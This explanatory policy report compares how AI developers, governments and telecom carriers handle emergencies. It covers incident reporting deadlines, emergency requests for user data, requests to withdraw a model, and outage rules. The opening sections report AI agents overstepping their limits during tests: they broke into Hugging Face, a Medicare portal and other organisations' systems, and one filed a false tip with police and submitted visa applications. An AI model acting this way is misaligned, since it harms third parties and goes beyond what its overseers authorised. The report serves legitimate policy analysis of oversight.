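Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents broke in between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage of it. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack itself, the review that uncovered the Medicare break-in might have started much later.

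On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's prompt described the exercise to Claude as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left the machines connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude got into three organisations' systems using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

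Anthropic later judged the incidents more harshly, finding that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company also agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. An outside investigator can check a company's account of an incident more easily than a government that has only received an email. Anthropic has not mentioned any duty for METR to tell a government what it finds.

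In October Anthropic reported more cases, most of which came from a review of test transcripts that began in July. In one, during a test on 18 July, a Claude model came across a website asking for information about a murder and submitted a false tip about seeing someone near the crime scene. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

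The same review found that Claude had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them. A department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the 19 to August 2026. Depending on which date is right, the delay was either more than a year or less than ten weeks. The official's date is probably more reliable, since the department received the forms.

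Anthropic contacted officials about the applications on Thursday 8 October, about two weeks after discovering them, and contacted the Super Intelligence Force the next day. The task force replied that notifying the government and repairing the harm were "not optional", but did not name a penalty for companies that fail to do so.

### Where the time went

The table covers cases in which a company had something to report. Where a cell is empty, the company may still have told an official without announcing it.

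| Event | When the company knew | First notice to a government | Through whom | Days from event to notice | Days from discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model enters Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Email to a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 | 29 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | | | | |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems during tests | By 30 July | | | | |
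| Claude model sends false tip to police, 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Philadelphia police | 81 | 9 |
| Claude models submit visa applications, one of them in May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | Direct contact with officials, then the Super Intelligence Force | At least 130 for the May application | At least 8 |

The Medicare and Philadelphia notices came almost equally late, but for different reasons. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find its case and another 29 to report it, while Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine to report it. In both cases, the company was unaware of what its model had done for most of that time.

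A reporting deadline shortens only the time between discovery and notice. If both companies had faced a 72-hour limit from discovery, like the one New York will introduce in January, Australia would have heard 26 days sooner and the Philadelphia police six days sooner. The notices would still have come 58 and 75 days after the events. To shorten the time before discovery, developers have to monitor their tests as they run. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would add monitoring during training and a system for intervening immediately when an agent does something unauthorised.

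These delays are weak evidence of what would happen if a deployed model were dangerous, because all the incidents occurred during tests and had ended by the time the companies reported them. A company that discovers a two-month-old break-in can persuade itself that another week of checking does no harm. It would have more reason to hurry if attackers were still using its public model, but it would also have more to lose by reporting the problem.

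### Requests and incidents that stay hidden

The publicly known cases are not a representative sample. The Information reported the GPT-5.6 request after Altman's message to staff. The detailed Medicare timeline exists because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents. The earlier request that Anthropic cut off one telecommunications company became known only during the dispute over the June order.

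A developer that quietly restricts a model after a phone call from a government agency has little reason to announce that it let officials decide what customers could use. The agency may not want to reveal what it knew about the danger either. There may be dozens of these undisclosed requests or none. If there are many, cooperation is probably faster and friendlier than the public disputes suggest, and outsiders could not estimate how often companies refuse.

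Undiscovered incidents make the record look better than it is. At the October hearing, Anthropic told Australian lawmakers that its review had found no unauthorised contact with their government's systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic did that review itself, which limits how reassuring the finding is. OpenAI's own list kept growing, and by the hearing it had notified Australia about a sixth government site. Google's Gemini has also broken into several systems by guessing login details, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The report gives no dates for the break-ins or for any notice to a government.

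### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and will set up a task force in Australia that uses local expertise. Anthropic restricted its own tests further, cutting live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour.

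The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November but did not publish the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is to explore protections for companies that report, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies share about cyberattacks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a new regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

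Both companies told parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents and that they would welcome a duty to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which relays a Reuters report. The review also recommended exploring a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. As in the United States, the threat of prosecution could slow companies' reports, so the protections for prompt reporting will be important.

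The closest thing to a new contact arrangement is the plan for national AI standards, due by the end of 2026. Albanese said the standards would require a "proper mode of notification", but he has not said how quickly companies would have to report. Neither the government nor OpenAI appears to have published a duty officer's number or named the agency to call first. The news agency AAP reported in September that the government would probably involve the ASD in mandatory reporting, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The ASD would be a better recipient than the public inbox, because it could act on a security flaw and it contacted OpenAI's Australian staff within a day of hearing about this flaw.

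The Australian government is considering six obligations for AI developers, including rapid notification and independent evaluation of their models, but not a duty to restrict or withdraw a model on request. The government would also need to read notifications sooner. OpenAI's email went unread for more than 35 hours, and a notification deadline for developers would not have shortened that delay. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that attackers now need about ten hours to exploit a newly detected flaw, down from about two and a half years.

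## Emergency requests for user data as a measure of speed

OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal waited in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Police with an urgent request to a technology company can usually reach someone faster. Large internet companies have answered emergency requests for user data for more than twenty years, many through teams that work around the clock. These requests are the oldest way for a government to get urgent help from a technology firm without a court order.

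### The American exception

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars American companies that carry or store messages from revealing them. Congress added an emergency exception in 2001. The current text, on FindLaw, lets a provider disclose messages to a "governmental entity" if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel clause in the U.S. Code (2010) covers customer records, such as names and login addresses.

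Under the law, a company "may" hand over the data, so it can also refuse, and the police then have to get a warrant or another legal order. A company that hands over data because an officer misled it has probably not broken the law, since the test is what the company honestly believed.

The Act's definition of a governmental entity includes only American bodies. A foreign police force can ask a US company for customer records, but it usually needs help from the US authorities to get the messages themselves.

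As a modest check on the practice, Congress requires the Attorney General to report each year to the judiciary committees of both houses the number of accounts whose data the Justice Department received through emergency requests. The count leaves out state and local police, who probably make most of the requests. Officials who ask a developer to restrict a model have no similar duty to report to Congress.

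### A request from start to finish

Suppose a detective is looking for a kidnapped child and believes the suspect planned the journey with ChatGPT. She would request the suspect's data through Kodex, an online portal that several technology companies use to receive police requests. OpenAI's user data policy (2025) requires all government requests for data to come through this portal. Microsoft also has a portal, open only to agencies and officers it has vetted, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*.

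The detective then fills in the request. OpenAI asks for her name and contact details, the nature of the emergency, why there is no time for a warrant, the kinds of records she wants, the period they cover, and how the records would help prevent the harm. Microsoft asks for a signed letter on official letterhead.

A person at the company reads each emergency request and decides whether to release the data. OpenAI judges requests case by case. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* describes a trained team that reviews every request individually, with support from lawyers. Apple has an emergency team on duty day and night. The reviewer cannot check the emergency in person, so she relies on whether the request is consistent and whether the data would help.

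If the reviewer agrees, the company releases the data. Microsoft sends legally required data back through its portal, and in emergencies it limits disclosure to what it believes would help. In the Ohio case, that might mean releasing the suspect's recent conversations but not two years of them. The company may delay telling the user. Google informs the user if it learns that the emergency has passed.

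A withdrawal request would need most of the same steps, and a developer could adapt the fixed list of questions for it.

### Volumes and refusals

Police make heavy use of emergency requests at the largest platforms. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) counts 81,064 US government requests for user data in the first half of 2025, of which 6 percent were emergencies, or nearly 4,900 (about 27 a day). The chart site Voronoi, working from Meta's data, puts the worldwide number of emergency requests at about 46,000 out of 374,516. If that is right, the share of requests that are emergencies is more than twice as high for governments outside the United States as for American ones, possibly because the ordinary route for foreign police, a treaty request to the Justice Department, is slow.

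AI developers receive far fewer emergency requests. The figures below come from two half-yearly OpenAI reports, the company's *Trust & transparency* page and an Anthropic report. The last column combines requests for messages with requests for account details.

| Company and period | Emergency requests | Emergency requests answered with data | Other requests for user data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
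| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 | 299 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 28 | Not stated | 766 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 legal demands for users' content but only one of ten emergency requests. The company doesn't explain the gap. Its reviewers may have doubted the danger or the sender, found no matching account, or told the officer to get a warrant. Ten cases are too few to establish a refusal rate, but they show that a voluntary channel doesn't guarantee disclosure, even when an officer writes that someone may die.

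The reports do not show how long companies take to answer emergency requests. Automattic's *Government information requests* gives the median time, in hours, that the company behind WordPress.com takes to respond to European authorities, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. It lists the first reply separately from the substantive response, which takes much longer because staff often have to ask the government questions first. These figures combine urgent and ordinary requests, so they can't serve as a benchmark for emergencies. Developers who want to show that they can act quickly could start by publishing the median for emergencies alone.

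### Europe's eight hours

The European Union has had a binding alternative since 18 August 2026. It consists of two laws, described in Salgado, Propp and Giacometti's *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework* (2026). A regulation lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce or preserve electronic evidence in a criminal case. A directive requires providers to name a legal representative or an office in the EU to receive those orders.

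A provider normally has ten days to hand over the data, but only eight hours in an emergency, according to Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026), which cites Article 10 of the regulation. An emergency is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure whose disruption would create such a threat. A provider that ignores an order can be fined up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*. For a large developer, that maximum is a third lower than the maximum fine for ignoring a withdrawal request under the AI Act.

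Under the regulation, a state that asks a provider in another member state for messages or similar data must normally notify the authorities there, who can object. In an emergency, the provider does not wait for them, and they have up to 96 hours to object to the use of data that the police may already hold. This order would also suit withdrawing a model, since a developer could restrict the model first and an independent body could review the reasons within four days.

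It isn't yet clear whether the binding rule is faster. The regulation is only a few months old, and companies don't publish emergency response times under either system. The eight-hour limit starts when the provider receives the order, so it excludes the time an investigator spends preparing the paperwork. A cooperative American company with night staff could well send a suspect's login address to the police in less than eight hours, and an officer in Ohio can request it without anyone's approval.

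The rule probably makes more difference with companies that are slow or doubt the request. Under the American exception, a reviewer who isn't persuaded can say no. Under the European rule, she has to produce the data or give one of a few legal reasons for not doing so. The European rule also requires every covered provider to have a contact in place in advance, so a company can't tell the police that their message went to the wrong department. AI developers have no such duty to name a contact for withdrawal requests.

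The system is patchy in practice. Denmark is outside it, and Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other states on the day it took effect. In April, ComplexDiscovery's *The EU’s E-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026) questioned whether it would work at all.

An EU order might also require a US company to hand over messages that American law bars it from giving to a foreign government. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that remove this obstacle, but it has only announced negotiations with the EU. It is also unclear how many AI products the regulation covers, since lawmakers wrote it for communication services and services that store or process data for their users.

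### Forged emergency requests

An officer without a warrant can be hard to tell from a criminal posing as one. In March 2022 Bloomberg News reported that in mid-2021 Apple and Meta had given hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. The hackers had sent emergency requests that appeared to come from police, some of them from police email accounts they had broken into. The chat service Discord confirmed that it had also answered a forged request. According to Bloomberg's sources, the hackers used the information for harassment and fraud.

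Fraudulent emergency requests work because no judge is involved. A company can check a forged warrant by looking up its court and case number, but an emergency request comes with only the officer's word. The claim that a life is in danger also discourages the reviewer from spending an hour on checks. The United States alone has about 18,000 police agencies, and a hacker needs to find only one with a weak password. In November 2024, the FBI was still warning companies about fraudulent emergency requests sent from stolen government email accounts.

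Portals are the main fix for forged requests. An officer has to register before making a request, so a stolen email address is no longer enough. Companies can also telephone the agency on a number they have found themselves, which should take a few minutes. In 2021 senators proposed a bill requiring courts to sign certain orders digitally, but it would not cover emergency requests, which are made without a court order.

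Both measures have gaps. A hacker who takes over an officer's portal account looks as genuine as the officer, and a small police station may have nobody to answer the phone at night. Human review still matters because a reviewer can notice that a request is oddly broad or asks for records that would not help the victim.

Withdrawal requests should be easier to verify than emergency data requests, because only a handful of agencies in each country would have reason to make one. A developer can also test a reported jailbreak, whereas a reviewer at Meta can't confirm that a kidnapping is happening. Someone forging a withdrawal request would need a working jailbreak, which the developer would want to know about anyway.

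### When developers call the police

Police also need to know that there is something to ask for before they can make an emergency request. Only OpenAI knew this in the case of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home and then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities".

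An automated review had flagged her messages, which included references to gun violence. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police and decided against it. OpenAI said that nothing had pointed to an imminent attack, according to AFP's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026). OpenAI banned her account, but she opened a second one.

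Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. In a letter that Thursday, OpenAI wrote that it had changed its rules several months earlier and would refer the same account to police if it found it today. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that reviewers take into account that a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of users who return after a ban. Solomon replied that he had not seen a detailed plan for putting any of this into practice.

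OpenAI now appears to contact police much more often than police contact it in emergencies. In a post on 30 October, it claimed to have made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). In the six months before that, it received 28 emergency requests. The post doesn't break down the referrals, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned an imminent threat or how many helped the police. Other firms have older rules for contacting police. Microsoft sometimes alerts them on its own initiative when it believes someone is about to come to harm, for example after a public post on Xbox Live.

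British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, alleging that the company chose not to warn the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. California courts have held since the 1970s that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten, but a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer at OpenAI may see only a few flagged messages from a stranger. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked the province's Supreme Court to review the privacy commissioner's order for documents about the case.

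Canada's justice minister threatened a new law if OpenAI did not change its approach. The EU already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, although it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a low threshold for mandatory reporting could harm privacy. He pointed out that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them.

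A strong objection to reporting users is that a company would have to pass on the private conversations of many people who were never going to hurt anyone. The objection is much weaker for reporting models, because a developer can tell the government about a jailbreak without naming the person who found it. A duty to report dangerous models could therefore be stricter than a duty to report dangerous users, though developers tend to handle both through the same safety staff.

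### From one record to a whole model

Requests to withdraw a model call for more caution than requests for user data. Mistakenly releasing one person's address harms that person and perhaps a few others, while mistakenly withdrawing a model interrupts the work of millions of people, possibly including hospitals and security teams. A reviewer who has ten minutes to decide about one account shouldn't have the same freedom to decide whether to withdraw a model.

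However, a developer can undo the withdrawal of a model, whereas a company can't take back somebody's address once a stalker has it. The developer can switch the model on again the same evening if the evidence turns out to be wrong. The June order shows that officials may not allow this, but a restriction with a fixed end, such as one lasting a few hours, would disrupt customers far less than an open-ended one. If a mistake would do no more harm than that, it seems reasonable to decide as quickly as companies do on emergency data requests.

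Experience with data requests carries over less well to withdrawal requests. Meta's reviewers see dozens of emergencies a day and learn to recognize false ones. A developer might get a withdrawal request once or twice a year, and the person on duty may never have handled one. The engineering is also harder, because withdrawing a model can break software that relies on it, while sending a file to a detective does not. Even so, Anthropic ended access less than five hours after the letter in June, so an eight-hour limit for completely withdrawing a hosted model seems reasonable.

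American law also protects a company that discloses a record in good faith, but this protection does not cover a developer that withdraws a model because of a false alarm. Such a developer would have to rely on emergency exceptions in its contracts or on a new law.

OpenAI's user data policy includes a procedure for government requests to remove or restrict content. The request must come in writing from an official government email address, explain its legal basis and identify the exact content. OpenAI then weighs the legal basis, its own rules and the effect on users' human rights. The policy sets no deadline and doesn't mention models, but an agency that wanted a model restricted could follow the same steps.

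The email address is the weak point, because hackers used stolen government accounts to obtain data in 2021. OpenAI could move these requests to the portal it already uses for the police. But the officials who pressed Anthropic in June worked for the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and would need to register before an emergency.

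## Emergency duties of telecommunications companies

Internet companies can choose whether to staff a desk that police can reach at night, but telephone companies have less choice in emergencies. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has regulated telephone and radio companies since 1934, sets emergency deadlines for them in minutes and hours. The government also has a procedure for asking mobile operators to switch off their networks, which is the closest existing parallel to a withdrawal request.

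### Reporting an outage

The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged telephone lines in Lower Manhattan and led to outages on mobile networks. In 2004 the FCC responded by requiring companies to report serious outages. Under *47 C.F.R. § 4.9*, a mobile, cable or landline company must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and meets a size threshold. The main threshold is 900,000 "user minutes", the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. A 30-minute outage affecting 30,000 users meets it, as does a five-hour outage affecting 3,000.

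The company must then file an initial report within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days. It can withdraw its notice if it finds that the outage was too small to require one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025). A company can therefore send the first notice before it understands the cause. OpenAI had no such two-stage system for the Medicare break-in and took 29 days to send its notice.

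If an outage might stop people from reaching 911, the telecommunications company must warn the affected call centres within 30 minutes, by telephone and in writing, and send a first update within two hours of that warning. The warning must include the area affected, the expected time of repair, the company's best information on the cause and a way to reach the company with questions. The same rules apply to outages affecting 988, the suicide and crisis line. Every year, the company must also confirm whom to contact at each 911 centre in its area. None of the published agreements with AI developers requires a similar check of contact details.

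At an FCC vote in autumn 2021, after Hurricane Ida, an FCC official complained that 911 centres had been the last to find out about critical network failures, according to a statement published by Radio World.

For disasters, the FCC runs a separate reporting system, which it created in 2007 after Hurricane Katrina. When the FCC activates it for a region, companies there report the state of their networks every day. Reporting was voluntary until February 2025, when a 2024 rule made it mandatory. Small operators had objected that they would not have the staff to file reports during a disaster. The FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026) partly addressed this objection by replacing ten worksheets with one form and adding a button for "no change since yesterday".

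Most of this information is not public, because the FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential. Until 2021 it shared them only with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). State and federal agencies can now apply for access if they need it for public safety.

### Alerts and priority repairs

Mobile companies can also carry Wireless Emergency Alerts, short warnings sent to phones in a threatened area. A 2006 law lets each company decide whether to take part, but companies that join must follow the FCC's rules, and those that don't must tell their customers. Frontier developers could sign up to withdrawal requests on the same terms, which would at least let hospitals and banks see which developers had refused.

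Under another programme, Telecommunications Service Priority, hospitals, police forces and other essential users register their lines in advance, and telephone companies repair those lines first after a disaster. The programme does not guarantee how quickly they will be repaired. A developer restoring a withdrawn model could use a similar list. Commerce improvised one in June, when it let about a hundred named organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before others.

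### From voluntary to mandatory roaming

After Superstorm Sandy caused long power cuts in 2012, the FCC considered new rules on network failures. The mobile industry offered a voluntary framework instead, and the FCC endorsed it in 2016. Among other things, the companies promised to let each other's customers use their networks in a disaster (known as roaming) where technically feasible, to lend each other equipment, and to work with local officials. A host company could refuse roaming if its own customers would suffer, and the company asking for help had to be doing all it could to repair its own network.

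In June 2022 the FCC made the framework mandatory for every company that runs its own mobile network. The FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2022) gives low participation as one reason. The framework had only seven signatories, one of them a trade association, and the FCC estimated that 63 regional and local companies had not signed. Another reason was that the trigger was too narrow, because the framework applied only when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had activated its communications support team and the FCC had activated its disaster reporting system. Wildfires and power shutoffs in California had not always met both conditions.

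The third reason was that the FCC saw "some evidence" that roaming under the voluntary framework had not worked as well as it could. The FCC let companies satisfy most of the new duties by certifying that they already followed the framework, but it excluded roaming for this reason. The evidence seems thin. AT&T told the FCC that it had always allowed roaming when it had capacity, even for companies outside the framework. The FCC had little means of checking such claims because companies did not have to test roaming in advance or report on it afterwards. It has since required both testing and reporting.

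Companies whose coverage overlaps must now sign roaming agreements before a disaster and test them. The FCC considers it reasonable for a company to check its network within four hours of a disaster and to open it to others within three hours of finishing the check. This is guidance, so a company can take longer if circumstances require. If the FCC asks, companies must report within 60 days on how their response went.

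The FCC estimated the set-up cost for the 63 smaller companies at about $945,000, or $15,000 each. Their trade associations objected that compliance would take up scarce staff time in an emergency. NTCA (2021), which represents rural carriers, reported that competitors had lent one of its members fuel, crews and generators after Hurricane Ida without being required to. It argued that a rule would mostly add procedure. The FCC replied that companies do most of the required work, such as signing agreements, before the emergency. This is a good answer, and it would also apply to a developer that had to name a duty officer.

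The 2022 order that made the framework mandatory says that action by either FEMA or the FCC triggers the duties, but the Congressional Research Service writes that both are needed, as under the voluntary version. A state can also ask the FCC to activate the duties, as Florida did for Hurricane Helene in 2024. The FCC could repeal the rules because Congress has never put them into a statute, and in 2025 the FCC began a general search for rules to delete. The companies' reports are confidential and the FCC has not published an assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether roaming now works better.

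### Standard Operating Procedure 303

Most telecommunications duties are about keeping a service running, but Standard Operating Procedure 303 sets out how officials can have mobile service shut down in an emergency and restored afterwards. Its main purpose is to prevent someone from setting off a bomb by phone.

*Will Secret-ish DHS Procedure to Cut Cell Phone Service Be Revealed* links the procedure to the use of mobile phones in the London bombings of July 2005. Officials in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels after the bombings, although cutting service would probably not have stopped the London attackers, who were suicide bombers. The National Communications System, a federal office that planned for communications in emergencies, approved the procedure on 9 March 2006, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy. The government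 did not publish it.

Public knowledge of the process comes largely from a presidential telecommunications advisory committee's summary, which EPIC quoted in court papers. EPIC's *Joint Appendix* (2014) names state homeland security advisers and representatives of the DHS operations centre as the officials who can decide on a shutdown. The decision goes to the National Coordinating Center, an office where government and industry work together on communications emergencies. According to the committee's summary, the centre authenticates the request, asks questions to establish whether a shutdown is necessary and then notifies the carriers in the area. It follows a similar process to restore service.

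Carriers take part voluntarily, according to the case summary on midpage (2015), so a company could presumably refuse. No response time is public.

The procedure covers several steps that officials and Anthropic had to improvise in June 2026. Under a procedure like 303, one office would have verified the request, questioned the requester and contacted Anthropic and its three cloud partners. The procedure also covers restoring service, whereas Lutnick's letter had no conditions for lifting the controls.

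However, the procedure has no public record of success. In August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's rail operator, cut mobile service in several stations for three hours to disrupt a protest over a fatal shooting by one of its police officers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* says that BART "supposedly" used Procedure 303. But BART is not among the bodies that can decide on a shutdown, and nothing published confirms the claim. Early reports that DHS used the procedure after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 were false, according to Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*. The public doesn't know how often officials have used it, if ever.

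After the BART shutdown, EPIC filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the procedure. DHS released a heavily redacted version, arguing that criminals could use the full text to impersonate officials and bypass its verification steps. In 2013, federal judge James Boasberg ordered DHS to release the procedure, but an appeals court reversed him in February 2015. The law exempts records whose release could endanger someone's life, and the court held that DHS did not have to identify who would be in danger, as Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015) explains. The court left open whether DHS could safely release some passages. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016, and EPIC eventually received portions of the text, according to EPIC's *Internet Kill Switch*.

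The DHS argument for secrecy is convincing for the verification steps, because forged emergency requests have already fooled Apple and Meta, and a forged shutdown could block thousands of 911 calls. The argument is much less convincing for the criteria, because knowing when officials may cut service doesn't enable someone to pose as an official. A withdrawal procedure for AI models could publish who may request a withdrawal, on what grounds and for how long, and keep only the codes and phone numbers secret.

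### The President's power over networks

If carriers refused a shutdown, the President might be able to order one. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, set out in the U.S. Code's *War powers of President*, lets the President direct carriers to give priority to defence communications while the country is at war. The President can also close radio stations or take them over, with compensation, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or a disaster. The power over wire communications requires a war or the threat of one, and lapses within six months after the war or threat ends, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 47 Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. Mobile networks rely on radio, so the broader power over radio stations probably covers them.

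JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls these powers "sweeping and perhaps troubling" because the President can use them without asking Congress. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes the section as "little used and largely forgotten". Some people have interpreted it as an internet "kill switch". Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced a bill to amend it, according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*.

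Section 706 would be a poor tool for withdrawing an AI model. A president could argue that a data centre is a facility for wire communication, since customers reach it through cables, but could use the power only if there were at least a threat of war. Closing the facility would also stop everything else that runs there, possibly including a hospital's records system.

The section protects carriers that follow a priority order from civil and criminal liability. Developers lack this protection, and it would be worth copying in a law on withdrawal requests.

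### Australia after the Optus outages

Australia has rewritten its rules after two outages at Optus, its second-largest telephone company. The first, a nationwide outage in November 2023, stopped thousands of people from reaching Triple Zero, the emergency number, and Optus paid more than A$12 million in penalties. On 18 September 2025 a firewall upgrade caused the second, which lasted almost 14 hours and caused more than 450 emergency calls to fail. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) links two deaths to the 2025 outage, while iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* reports four.

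Optus also used a wrong email address, according to the headline of Critical Comms' *Optus update*. OpenAI made a similar mistake with its Medicare notice a year later. Even a regulated company with a legal duty and decades of experience can write to the wrong address, which is a good argument for the American rule that companies confirm their contacts every year.

Since 1 November 2025, Australian carriers have had to report in real time any outage that affects emergency calls, and update their reports every six hours during the first day. They must submit a full report within 45 days, according to ChannelNews' *Canberra To Enforce Real-Time Triple Zero Outage Reporting*. They also have to test emergency calls when they upgrade their networks.

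Parliament has also created a Triple Zero Custodian, an official who oversees the emergency call system. The Custodian can require the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), to issue a written direction to a carrier, but can't enforce anything alone (Bird & Bird, *Spotlight on Australia's outages and emergency call services regulation*, 2025). A carrier that doesn't comply with a direction faces a penalty of up to A$30 million for each failure (Australia's Department of Infrastructure, *Triple Zero Custodian*).

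This division of work might suit AI. CAISI could keep its cooperative relationship with developers and still have the right to require another agency to act on a serious jailbreak. Developers might still be less candid with CAISI, but they would at least know in advance how a case could be passed to the other agency.

Australia may also follow the FCC on mutual aid. Its government was considering whether to compel carriers to make information-sharing agreements, according to iTnews' *Triple Zero Custodian might force telcos to share info* (2025).

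The stricter rules have not ended outages. The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage* reported that an Optus outage on 11 September 2026 lasted 76 minutes and disrupted some emergency calls. ACMA had sued Optus in July over the 2025 outage, alleging 1,005 breaches with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 each. If the court imposed a fifth of the combined maximum, Optus would pay about four times what it paid for the 2023 outage.

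The telecommunications deadlines are mostly much shorter than California's and New York's deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

| Duty | Clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| US: warn an affected 911 or 988 centre | Company discovers the outage | 30 minutes |
| US: notify the FCC of a large outage | Company discovers the outage | 120 minutes, longer for internet telephone services |
| US: initial and final outage reports | Company discovers the outage | 72 hours and 30 days |
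| US: report network status in a disaster | FCC activates the reporting system | Daily |
| US: open the network to other companies' customers | Disaster | About 7 hours, as guidance |
| US: shut down mobile service under Procedure 303 | Request | Not public |
| Australia: report an outage affecting emergency calls | Outage | Real time, then every 6 hours on the first day |
| Australia: full report | Outage | 45 days |

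### Applying the telecommunications rules to AI

Nobody appears to have proposed applying the outage and roaming rules as a whole to AI developers. The closest proposals concern licensing. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that licensing would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Neither President Trump's June 2026 order nor the proposed critical infrastructure sector would introduce licensing.

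Licensing matters in an emergency because it settles the regulator's authority beforehand. A mobile company can't operate without permission to use radio frequencies. It has dealt with the FCC for decades, and the FCC has an enforcement bureau. When the FCC proposed making the roaming framework mandatory, no company that commented disputed its power to do so. By contrast, an agency that used a new or borrowed power to order a developer to withdraw a model might have to defend that power in court first, as the legal doubts about the June order suggest.

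Telecommunications rules usually work partly because there are few operators, and AI is easier in this respect because it has even fewer. The FCC's roaming order covers about 69 mobile companies, some of them tiny. Europe's strictest AI duties will probably apply to about 5 to 15 companies, most of which could afford a duty desk far more easily than a rural carrier could. That is few enough for a regulator to learn the name of every person with authority to switch off a frontier model.

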